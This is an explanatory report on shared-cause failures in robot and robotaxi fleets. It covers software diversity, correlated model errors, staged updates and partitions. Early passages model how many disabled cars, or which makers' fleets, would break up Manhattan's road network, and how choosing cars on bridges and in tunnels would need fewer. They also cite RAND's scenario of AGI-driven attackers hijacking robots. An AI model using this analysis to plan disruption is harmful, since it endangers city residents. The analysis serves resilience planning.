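In their model, stopped cars block a road when they stand so close together across all its lanes that no other car can weave between them. For two adjacent lanes, this happens when two stopped cars are less than s = 14 metres apart along the road, measured from centre to centre. If cars stop at random places on a road of length L, any one such pair is that close with probability (s/L)(2 − s/L). A road with ℓ lanes needs ℓ − 1 such pairs side by side. With ρ disabled cars per kilometre in each lane, there are (Lρ)^ℓ ways to pick one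 car from every lane, so the probability that the road is impassable is about

P = 1 − [1 − ((s/L)(2 − s/L))^(ℓ−1)]^((Lρ)^ℓ)

On a one-kilometre road with six disabled cars in each lane, the formula gives 64% for two lanes and 15% for three. It closely matched traffic simulations, and it also worked when Vivek and colleagues took the recorded positions of real drivers and picked cars at random to disable.

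They then used the formula to give every street in Manhattan a probability of closing, closed streets at random with those probabilities, and checked which junctions were still connected. The street network broke into separate pieces at about 13 disabled cars per kilometre per lane. That is about 10% of the cars that would fit on the streets, or 30% of the cars on them in medium traffic. Below about 10 disabled cars per kilometre per lane, people could still reach hospitals and fire stations from nearly everywhere, while above 20 almost every road was impassable.

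Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each made around 10% of the vehicles registered in New York. Vivek and colleagues calculated that disabling one maker's cars at rush hour would have more than a 40% chance of breaking up the road network, and disabling two makers' cars would have more than a 95% chance. If the cars were instead divided among 20 separate networks, an attack on one of those networks would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up the road network.

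The threshold depends on the assumption that every disabled car stays in its lane and nobody pushes it aside. A few strong people can often move a car that rolls freely, so the model is too pessimistic about anything beyond the first hour or so. The model also places the disabled cars at random, and an attacker who could pick cars on bridges and in tunnels would need far fewer. Finally, the threshold covers only streets that nobody can get through, while the same study puts the start of disruptive jams at about five disabled cars per kilometre per lane.

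No robotaxi fleet is close to this threshold. The simulated Manhattan kept more than 95% of its street connections with 2,500 cars disabled, about twice as many as Waymo had in San Francisco in September 2026. But fewer cars can cause local damage. In one simulated run, the same 2,500 cars blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. In the San Francisco blackout, far fewer stopped cars delayed an ambulance.

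### One software update away

A hijacked machine can do worse than stop. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND, argues that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", because a robot's body can often do more than its current software makes it do. If someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper describes as AI able to perform any intellectual task that a human can, an attacker could use it to find a weakness common to many existing robots and direct them all.

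An update can't add hands, stronger motors or a bigger battery, though. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that a hacked Roomba vacuum cleaner could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Their worst case requires robots that move easily, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run an advanced model. Most of the millions of robots in their estimate are cars, drones and simpler mobile machines, and Vermeer and colleagues describe the humanoid market as still young.

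Computing power is the weakest of these limits, because a robot can take instructions over a network from a model running elsewhere. Owners could cut that connection, but they would have to notice the attack first. An attacker would also need access to each maker's robots, as well as control software for each type of body, so a single update could not take over millions of different machines. It might take over one maker's entire range if those robots share firmware, as Unitree's do.

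Cars and large drones are already heavy and fast enough to be dangerous, so RAND's argument adds little to the ordinary worry about hijacking them. It matters more for machines whose software keeps them well below what their hardware can do. Suppose a robot's motors can drive it at 3 metres per second, but its software limits it to 1. An attacker who removes the limit triples the robot's top speed, which multiplies the energy of a collision at top speed by nine. A robot whose motors can't exceed 1 metre per second would stay within the limit whatever software it ran, but an inspector who tested both robots with their standard software would record the same top speed.

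## Whether diverse software makes failures independent

When every robot runs the same software, a fault in it reaches them all. One possible remedy is to use different software. The classic approach is N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from one specification. One machine runs all the programs side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer.

An operator can run both software versions in every robot or give each version to half the fleet. Running both in one robot protects that robot. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes Airbus flight controls in which one computer monitors another that runs different software. If the two disagree by too much, the pair shuts down and another pair takes over. If half the fleet runs version A and half runs version B, no single robot gets safer, but a fault in A can stop only half of them.

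These arrangements solve different problems, and one can worsen the problem that the other solves. Suppose every robot carries both versions and stops when they disagree. If low sun confuses version A, stopping reduces the risk of collisions, but every robot facing the sun stops at the same time because they all carry the same pair. Neither arrangement helps when both versions rely on the same faulty map, failed phone network or overloaded remote staff.

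How well either one works depends on how often A and B fail on the same input.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write the same program. The program, a small part of an imaginary missile defence system, checked a set of radar points against 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students chose their own development methods and were told not to discuss the work with each other.

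Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same one million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a well-tested reference program. Any difference counted as a failure.

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1% of the total, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

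To test independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more programs should fail on the same input by chance. If program i fails with probability p_i, the probabilities that none fails and that exactly one fails are

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

and the probability that at least two fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* puts the expected number at 127 in a million inputs. The actual number was 1,255. That is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

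| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Failures shared by three or more programs are even harder to explain by chance. They occurred on 704 inputs, when fewer than one would be expected if programs with these failure rates failed independently. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input.

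Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) also found apparently different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs. Certain special cases caused trouble in several parts of the problem.

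Voting still reduced the average failure rate from about 700 inputs in a million for a single program to about 40 for three programs voting together. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that some groups of three were nevertheless considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

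### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, an early advocate of N-version programming, and three former students (Kelly, Lyu and Joseph) objected that the experiment had not tested the method properly. They said that the programmers were students doing a class project, that the problem was small, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that nobody had imposed a disciplined development process. Their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had found very few identical faults.

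In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had also used students, and that the published failure rates from earlier UCLA experiments were much worse. The students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, which only checked that a program was fit for the experiment. As for the lack of identical faults, voting breaks down when programs fail on the same input, even if their underlying mistakes differ, and the UCLA group had not reported a test for such failures. A NASA-led team that included Kelly ran such a test on 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

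The reply is convincing on independence, but the critics had a better case on the size of the effect. According to Bishop, later experiments with stricter processes produced fewer shared faults, and in one of them 11 of 12 programs had no known faults after thorough testing. Bishop also thinks the missile problem may be close to a worst case. It combines many intermediate results with "or" conditions, which hide an error in one condition unless all the others are false. Since the same inputs make those other conditions false in every program, hidden errors in different programs tend to appear on the same inputs.

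Knight and Leveson objected to calculations that multiplied failure rates to claim extremely high reliability, such as one failure in a billion flight hours. They did not claim that N-version programming was useless.

### Why some inputs defeat everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a general reason to expect joint failures. Let θ(x) be the fraction of all possible developers whose program would fail on input x. This is the difficulty of x. If two developers work separately, the probability that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that occur in use, this becomes

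P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, so separately developed programs fail together at least that often, and more often whenever some inputs are harder than others.

Suppose a delivery robot meets only low sun and rain, each half the time. Developers build their versions of its software around cameras, which cope worse with low sun than with rain.

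| Condition | Chance that one version fails | Chance that two versions both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 0.09 | 0.0081 |
| Heavy rain | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.0041 |

If the versions failed independently overall, the probability that both fail would be 0.05² = 0.0025. The variance of the difficulty adds 0.04² = 0.0016, which brings it to 0.0041. Within each condition, the versions do fail independently. But when one version fails, it is probably facing low sun, which makes the other more likely to fail too.

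The gap is much larger when difficult inputs are rare. If 99% of inputs cause no failures and each of the other 1% makes a tenth of versions fail, each version fails on average once in 1,000 inputs. Two versions fail together once in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate expected if failures were independent. In an illustration by Eckhardt and Lee, reaching a failure probability below one in a billion takes five voting versions if failures are independent, but 17 under their own model.

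Adding more software versions to a majority vote can make a wrong result more likely. If 60% of developers would write software that gets a particular input wrong, a majority vote of three independently written versions gets it wrong 65% of the time.

### Making the versions different on purpose

The two camera versions fail together because low sun is hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

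P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Covariance can be negative. Suppose a version built around lidar, which measures distance with laser light, fails 1% of the time in low sun and 9% in heavy rain. Its overall failure rate is the same as the camera version's, but the two now fail together with probability 0.0009 in either condition, which is lower than the 0.0025 expected under independence.

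An operator shouldn't count on diverse programs failing together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini saw no way to justify assuming such negative covariance for a real system. It did occur in a nuclear reactor project that Bishop describes, where some pairs of faults coincided much less often than chance would predict, because one program could fail only by wrongly giving a 1 and the other only by wrongly giving a 0.

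A very different method can also be too unreliable to help. If the lidar version failed 5% of the time in low sun and 45% of the time in rain, it and the camera version would fail together 0.45% of the time, slightly more often than two camera versions would.

### Do learned systems make the same mistakes?

Developers of learned systems often start from the same public models and train on the same data, so two products with different names may have a lot in common. The evidence from robots is still thin. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested several control policies, the learned programs that choose a robot's movements. Policies with different architectures failed "in highly correlated ways" and for similar reasons. The paper suggests that their shared training data, a collection of robot recordings called DROID, may be the cause, but doesn't show that it is.

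No policy succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. Two policies that each fail at least 70% of the time must fail together at least 40% of the time, whatever their training, so the result is weak evidence about the rare failures of a robot good enough to sell.

Other robot studies found more variety. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) reports that every policy tested on a real robot got stuck in repeated movements and gripped objects unsteadily, but that the policies differed widely in how well they recovered. In *RoboArena* (2025), models that generate actions one step at a time did better at picking up and stacking objects, while models that generate movements by diffusion did well at sliding and wiping. Under Littlewood and Miller's formula, this kind of difference lowers the probability of joint failure, but neither study measured joint failures on the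 same inputs.

Studies of language models are much larger, but they don't involve robots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, versus 33% expected by chance. This rate was higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

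Identical errors matter most in voting, because models that give the same wrong answer can outvote a correct one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. In a mixed fleet, it matters less whether the errors are identical, because if one version stops in a junction and another drives onto the pavement, both have failed.

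Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, choosing the second model from a different family lowered the correlation between the two models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the researchers read the judgements another way. Each model had a high error rate, so the two would often have been wrong together even if their errors had been uncorrelated.

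Correlation matters far more when failures are rare. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 inputs, independence predicts one joint failure in a million. A correlation of 0.36 gives about 361, and 0.26 gives about 261. Switching to a different family would then prevent more than a quarter of joint failures, but the rest would still be hundreds of times more frequent than under independence. (Nobody has measured these correlations for robots on the road.)

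### Programs written by AI

AI coding agents make extra versions much cheaper to write. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no errors on the million inputs.

The other 21 often failed together. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, while about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Much of this overlap came from a single geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

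Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a smaller improvement than in 1986. It helped most against unusually bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting can therefore protect against one very bad version, even if it does little about a mistake that most versions share.

This experiment tested ordinary software on one small problem. It may be relevant to a robot's hand-written rules, such as how long to wait at a dark traffic light, but it provides little evidence about how a trained vision system fails.

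### What a mixed fleet costs

A second version needs its own testing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini calculate that about 4,600 tests without a failure are needed for 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. Splitting those tests between two versions gives each 2,300, which is enough for the same confidence only in a limit of one failure in 500 demands.

Running two software versions also divides the fleet's road experience. In the earlier example of a scattered fault, a fleet of 4,000 cars had 17 failures, five before anyone noticed the fault and 12 before the correction reached every car. If only half the cars have the fault, five failures still happen before anyone notices, but only six happen during the correction, for a total of 11. If the other half has a comparable fault of its own, the total rises to 22. The fleet has more failures, even though both versions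 are equally good, because engineers have to learn about each fault separately.

Running two versions on the same inputs and comparing their outputs can recover some of this loss. Any disagreement indicates a possible fault, even if nobody has worked out the right answer in advance. Bishop reports that this method found 31 of 33 faults in one repeat of the reactor experiment. It doesn't detect mistakes where both versions give the same wrong answer.

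Separate development also limits communication between engineers. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because it would have restricted contact between software and system engineers, and that contact helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Both versions would contain any fault in the requirements they share.

Two correct versions can also clash. Bishop gives the example of two trains approaching the same stretch of track. Stopping either train is safe, but if two programs control the signals, they must choose the same train. Inside a robot, one planner might steer left round a pillar and the other right, and a robot that averaged the two would hit the pillar. Between robots, a version that always gives way and a version that edges forward may each work well with copies of itself, but on a narrow street each may wrongly predict what the other will do. Engineers have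 three kinds of pair to test with two versions (A with A, A with B, and B with B) and ten with four.

Mixing vehicles that drive differently can sometimes help traffic. In the simulated lines of 100 vehicles described earlier, human-driven cars partly interrupted the slowdowns that automated cars amplified. But those human drivers were already on the road, and adding a second robotaxi program might not have the same effect.

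### Splitting a fleet in two

Suppose 4,000 robots run version A, and a shared fault stops them all on one day in 1,000, for an average of four stopped robots a day. The operator moves half of them to version B, which is newer and less tested, so a shared fault stops all the version B robots on two days in 1,000. The table compares the original fleet with two mixed fleets. In one, the versions fail independently. In the other, conditions on some days make both versions more likely to fail, so B also fails on a tenth of the days when A does.

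| | Version A only | A and B, independent | A and B, some shared hard days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number stopped per day | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| At least 2,000 stopped | Once in 1,000 days | Once in 333 days | Once in 345 days |
| All 4,000 stopped | Once in 1,000 days | Once in 500,000 days | Once in 10,000 days |
| Average square of the number stopped | 16,000 | 12,000 | 12,800 |

The split halves the largest failure that a fault in one version can cause, but it raises the average number of stopped robots by 50% and makes large failures about three times as frequent. The shared hard days barely change the average, but they make the loss of the whole fleet 50 times as frequent as it would be with independent versions. That is still only a tenth as frequent as with version A alone.

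If each stopped robot does the same amount of harm, the operator should keep version A everywhere and spend the money on improving it. If harm grows with the square of the number stopped, as delays roughly do, splitting the fleet between A and B is worthwhile even though B is worse. When some days are hard for both versions, the split stays worthwhile until B's shared fault occurs about 2.8 times as often as A's. A city with three roads to its hospital might accept an even worse version B if 2,000 stopped robots would leave one of those roads open and 4,000 would block all three.

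## Limiting the damage: staged updates, partitions and spare capacity

An operator that runs one software version in all its cars doesn't have to install it in all of them on the same day. In a staged rollout, an update goes to a small part of the fleet first, and the operator widens the release if no problem appears. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), a design for governing AI systems, gives the usual order as canary, expanded and full release, with a return to the previous approved version if the measurements get worse. (The name comes from the birds that miners carried to detect gas.)

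### What a trial can reveal

The rule of three gives a rough idea of how long a trial has to last. If a fault strikes with probability p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without meeting it is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

A fault that causes more than about 3/n failures per mile has less than a 5% chance of causing no failures in n miles. After n miles without a failure, 3/n is therefore a 95% upper bound on the failure rate per mile.

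Suppose 100 test cars each drive 200 miles a day, 20,000 miles in total. To be reasonably confident that a fault causes no more than one failure per million miles, they need to drive 3 million miles without a failure, which takes 150 days. If all 4,000 cars in the fleet had the update, they would drive 800,000 miles a day, and a fault with that failure rate would cause a failure about every 1.25 days.

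Much shorter trials can still catch frequent faults. The table covers a hypothetical trial in which 100 cars run the update for one week, then 1,000 cars run it for a second week before the full release.

| The fault strikes once in | Chance that it appears in week 1 | Chance that it appears by the end of week 2 | Expected failures in the first week of full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | Almost certain | Almost certain | 560 |
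| 100,000 miles | 75% | Almost certain | 56 |
| 1 million miles | 13% | 79% | 5.6 |
| 10 million miles | 1.4% | 14% | 0.56 |

If failures are scattered, the faults that a short trial misses are mostly the ones that cause few failures per week. Staging also reduces the number of failures between the first one and the correction. A one-in-a-million fault would show up sooner in the full fleet than in the 100 test cars, but if the correction then took 14 days, the full fleet would have about 11 more failures in the meantime, compared with an average of 0.3 for the test cars.

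Delaying an update can also lead to crashes. If the update removes a fault that causes one crash per million miles, and each car drives 200 miles a day, keeping the other 3,900 cars on the old version for 150 days allows about 117 crashes. An operator should therefore release a safety fix faster than a new feature.

Somebody also has to notice the failure. Waymo's school-bus fault led to 12 known traffic citations in about seven weeks across a fleet of about 3,000 cars. At that rate, 100 cars would average one citation in about 18 weeks, so a small trial would probably have missed the fault unless engineers reviewed every encounter with a school bus. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of several companies that test automated vehicles, found no universal threshold for release. The companies decide by combining requirements, measurements and engineering judgement.

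### Faults that wait for a rare day

Suppose a city has a major blackout once every five years on average. A 150-day trial there has about an 8% chance of including one, so it would probably miss a fault that only a blackout triggers. Adding test cars doesn't help, because they all drive through the same 150 days.

Even a trial that included a blackout could miss failures that appear only above a certain fleet size. In the earlier example of 25 remote staff, if each car requested help after every five minutes of driving, 100 cars would hardly have to wait, but 500 would overwhelm the staff.

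Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, estimate risk separately for each class of situation. After t successful tests in a class, they put the probability of failure there at 1/(2 + t). The overall estimate is

p₁/(2 + t₁) + p₂/(2 + t₂) + …

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each class in actual driving. Haensel and colleagues update these shares with data from every vehicle in the fleet.

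For example, suppose blackouts make up one situation in 10,000. After a million successful tests in ordinary conditions and none in a blackout, ordinary driving adds one in a million to the estimated risk, and blackouts add half of one in 10,000. Blackouts then account for 98% of the estimated risk, and more ordinary tests would not lower that share. But 998 successful tests in simulated blackouts would reduce blackouts' contribution to one in 10 million.

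The starting value of one half is a convention, so these numbers aren't measured risks. The method is more useful for deciding what to test next. It can't help with kinds of situations nobody has thought to list, and each new software version has to go through the tests again.

Operators can also rehearse their response to events that could disrupt a whole fleet. Smart Cities Dive (2025) quotes a paper co-authored by Matthew Wansley, a professor at the Cardozo School of Law, which proposes simulated emergencies to test how robotaxi companies would respond. Such an exercise could include the hotline, tow crews and remote staff, which a test of the driving software would leave out.

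### Do miles on the old software count?

Cars must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to establish with 95% confidence that they are as safe as the average American driver. This classical calculation applies the rule of three to a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance (Strigini, 2021). A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would take just under a year, but their software would probably change several times in that time.

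An operator would therefore like to count the old version's miles towards the new one, but even a small doubt about the update can outweigh a very good record. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, start with an extreme case. Suppose the old version is known to fail one time in 10,000, and an assessor is 99% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, there is a 1% chance that the new version always fails. Its expected failure probability is then just over one in 100, about 100 times that of the old version.

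The first test would expose a version that always failed, so clean miles on the new version quickly improve this result. The researchers calculate the improvement using conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. The conservative method needs only a few beliefs from the assessor. It then uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer.

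Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to driverless cars. If an assessor starts with 90% confidence that the old version is 100 times safer than a human driver, showing with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human takes 69 million fatality-free miles instead of 275 million. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence, the test takes 476 million miles.

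The new version's requirement depends on how sure the assessor is that the update did no harm. Let θ be the confidence that the old version meets its design goal g (here 0.9), and let φ be the confidence that the new version is no worse. Let p be the human death rate per mile, and let a and b be the clean miles on the old and new versions. The least favourable prior contains three possibilities, with these weights after the test:

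both versions meet the goal: (θ + φ − 1) × e^(−g(a + b))

both are slightly worse than a human: (1 − θ) × e^(−p(a + b))

the old one is nearly perfect, the new one slightly worse than a human: (1 − φ) × e^(−pb)

Confidence in the new version is the first weight divided by the sum of all three. The miles driven by the old version, a, reduce the second weight but not the third, because a nearly perfect old version would also have produced a clean record.

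| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Confidence that it is as safe as a human, after 69 million clean miles on the old version | Further clean miles needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | None |
| 99% | 94% | 19 million |
| 80% | 74% | 170 million |

At Waymo's recent pace of four million miles a week, driving 19 million miles takes about five weeks and driving 170 million takes about ten months. The 170 million miles is far more than the 69 million the old version needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had direct reasons to trust the old version, but trusts the new one only through the comparison.

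The 99% figure is hard to justify from experience alone. An operator would need about 300 harmless updates in a row to support it, by the rule of three. Waymo's school-bus fault came with a routine release, which shows that an update can make at least one behaviour worse.

Littlewood and colleagues show that using beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly better. In an invented example, the old version is equally likely to be perfect or to fail one time in ten. The new version has the same chance of being perfect, but otherwise fails only one time in 100. After 50 clean tests, an assessor who used the old prior would expect a failure about once in 2,000 uses, when the correct figure is about once in 265. Tests are less likely to reveal the rarer fault, so passing them is weaker evidence that it isn't there.

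Some engineers doubt that miles driven with earlier versions of learned software should count at all as evidence that a new version is safe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that carrying over evidence from earlier versions of machine-learning components is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain well enough how the components work. Retraining can change a model's behaviour in situations unrelated to the purpose of the update.

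Old evidence loses value when driving conditions change, even if the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving. With 90% confidence that summer is no harder than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

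#### When the test miles resemble one another

All these calculations treat miles as independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop this assumption and allow one success to make the next more likely. A long clean record could then also mean that the tests were all easy in the same way, or that the checks kept missing the same kind of failure.

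This limits how much confidence failure-free tests can justify. If an assessor starts with 70% confidence that a simple system has no faults and 10% confidence that its test results are positively correlated, the worst-case confidence in its reliability can't rise above 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%, however many tests it passes. For software that certainly has some faults, such as a driving system, more failure-free tests can eventually lower this confidence. Even good software should fail occasionally, so a long enough perfect record makes flawed testing more plausible.

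The decline may begin only after a very large number of miles, and the result depends on the pessimistic prior. But fleets do face the underlying problem, because thousands of cars driving in the same city during a dry week repeat many of the same tests. An operator would learn more from fewer miles in varied weather and places.

### How quickly to widen a release

An operator can ask how much further the fleet can drive before the risk of an accident gets too high, instead of estimating a failure rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this the confidence horizon in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022). If an assessor starts with 92% confidence that a system has no dangerous faults, and the system then drives some distance without an accident, the assessor can be 95% confident that it will drive about five times that distance more without one.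 With 82% initial confidence, the further distance is only equal to the distance already driven, and with 50%, it is a fifth of it.

Suppose 100 cars run an update for four weeks without an accident, a record of 400 car-weeks. At a factor of five, this record supports another 2,000 car-weeks. The whole fleet of 4,000 would use that up in half a week, but 500 cars could drive for four weeks. If they also had no accident, the record would be 2,400 car-weeks, enough for 3,000 cars to drive for another four weeks. If those cars had no accident either, the record would then cover the full fleet for 18 weeks.

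The same reasoning applies when the operator adds cars at a constant rate. Total driving then grows with the square of time, so a factor of five in car-weeks becomes only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, in calendar time. A clean year therefore supports about another year and a half. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes a similar argument for airliners. A new type at first needs only enough evidence to cover a few aircraft for about six months, and those months of operation then provide evidence for a larger fleet.

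Bishop and colleagues think the method suits machines with narrow tasks in controlled places, such as a heavy truck in a mine. For cars on public roads, they recommend it only for the early phase of use. These cars' software is too complex to be assumed free of faults, and frequent updates make past driving an unreliable guide to future driving. Future conditions also have to resemble past ones, and a single accident destroys all the confidence in the calculation. The schedule above is therefore optimistic, but it shows why going straight from 100 cars to 4,000 is hard to defend.

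### Going back and stopping

A rollback is useful mostly because it is fast. In the earlier example of a fault that strikes once in 10,000 car-days, a fleet of 4,000 has on average 12 more failures if the correction takes 30 days. If the cars keep the previous version in memory and can return to it within a day, the average falls to 0.4. Waymo needed about two weeks to install each of its new corrections for school buses and freeways.

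Rolling back an update isn't always possible or safe. The old version may not work with new maps, or may lack an urgent fix. It may also contain a security hole that an attacker could reopen by forcing a rollback. This is why *The Alignment Flywheel* allows rollback only to an approved earlier version.

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows how badly an update can go without staging or an easy way to undo it. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a new data file to Windows computers that ran its protection software. The file used 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20, and the computers crashed when the program tried to read the 21st. The fault had been in the program for months, but no earlier file had triggered it.

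CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Customers could delay new versions of the program, but CrowdStrike sent such data files to everyone at once, though it later began to release them in stages too.

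A robot operator should stage updates to maps, settings and lists of rules as carefully as updates to code. A robot also needs a way to recover without the network, for instance by returning to the old version if the new one fails to start three times. That check wouldn't catch a version that starts normally but makes the robot drive badly.

A stop command can reach connected cars within seconds, much faster than any rollback. But it stops them all at once, so it is itself a shared cause of failure. Suppose software faults would stop the whole fleet once in 1,000 days, and someone sends a stop command by mistake or in an attack once in 2,000 days. Fleet-wide stops are then 50% more frequent than without the command.

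The command can do less damage if it has several levels, such as accepting no new trips, parking after the current trip, pulling over now and stopping on the spot. An operator can also limit it to one district or software version, and require two people to approve the most drastic level. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways was a mild restriction of this kind, because the cars kept driving on other roads.

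Designers also have to decide what a car does when it loses its network connection. If it stops, a network failure halts the fleet, as apparently happened in Wuhan, but if it keeps driving, a stop command can't reach it during the failure. A reasonable compromise is to let a disconnected car drive for a few minutes and then park by itself, though it could still cause harm in those minutes.

### What partitions change

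Partitions limit how many units one cause can reach. Separate servers contain a server failure, and separate update groups contain a bad release. Suppose 4,000 cars share the same servers and update schedule, and some cause stops them all on one day in 1,000. The operator then divides them into equal groups, each with its own servers and update schedule. Each group still stops on one day in 1,000, but only one cause in ten gets past the partitions and stops every car.

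| Groups | Cars stopped by a contained failure | Contained failures | All 4,000 stopped by one cause | Average square of the number stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | Once in 1,000 days | 16,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | Once in 278 days | Once in 10,000 days | 5,200 |
| 10 | 400 | Once in 111 days | Once in 10,000 days | 3,050 |
| 100 | 40 | Once in 11 days | Once in 10,000 days | 1,760 |

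Every row averages four stopped cars a day, but the average of the squared daily count, which delay roughly follows, falls sharply. Most of that benefit comes from the first few groups. With ten groups, causes that cross the partitions contribute more than half of the last column, so the operator should look for those next. One could be a login service, certificate or map supplier that every group shares.

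How the operator forms the groups also matters. Suppose the 4,000 cars work in ten cities, 400 in each. If each city is an update group, a bad release can stop all 400 cars in one city. If each group instead contains a tenth of every city's cars, the same release can stop 40 cars in each city. If delay grows with the square of the number stopped in a city, the second arrangement causes a tenth of the delay, because 10 × 40² is 16,000 and 400² is 160,000. Spreading a trial over ten cities also tests the release in more kinds of weather and on more kinds of road. But cars with different versions then share the same streets, so engineers have to check that the versions work together.

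Spreading the groups doesn't help with a local blackout, which affects every car in the district. Partitioning remote staff into separate teams keeps a surge in San Francisco from slowing down answers in Phoenix, but it also prevents idle staff in Phoenix from helping. An operator with 100 staff for ten cities might reserve six for each and assign the other 40 to cities where requests rise.

### Spare staff, fewer cars and a way off the road

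A fleet needs many more remote staff for a shared emergency than for an average day. For the 500 cars in the queue example, keeping up with a request from each car after every five minutes of driving would take about 83 remote staff instead of 25, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

Workers would have less to do if one answer could apply to many cars. If ten cars are waiting at a junction with a dark traffic signal, a worker could confirm once, instead of ten times, that the signal is out and that cars should treat the junction as a four-way stop. However, a wrong answer would then affect all ten cars.

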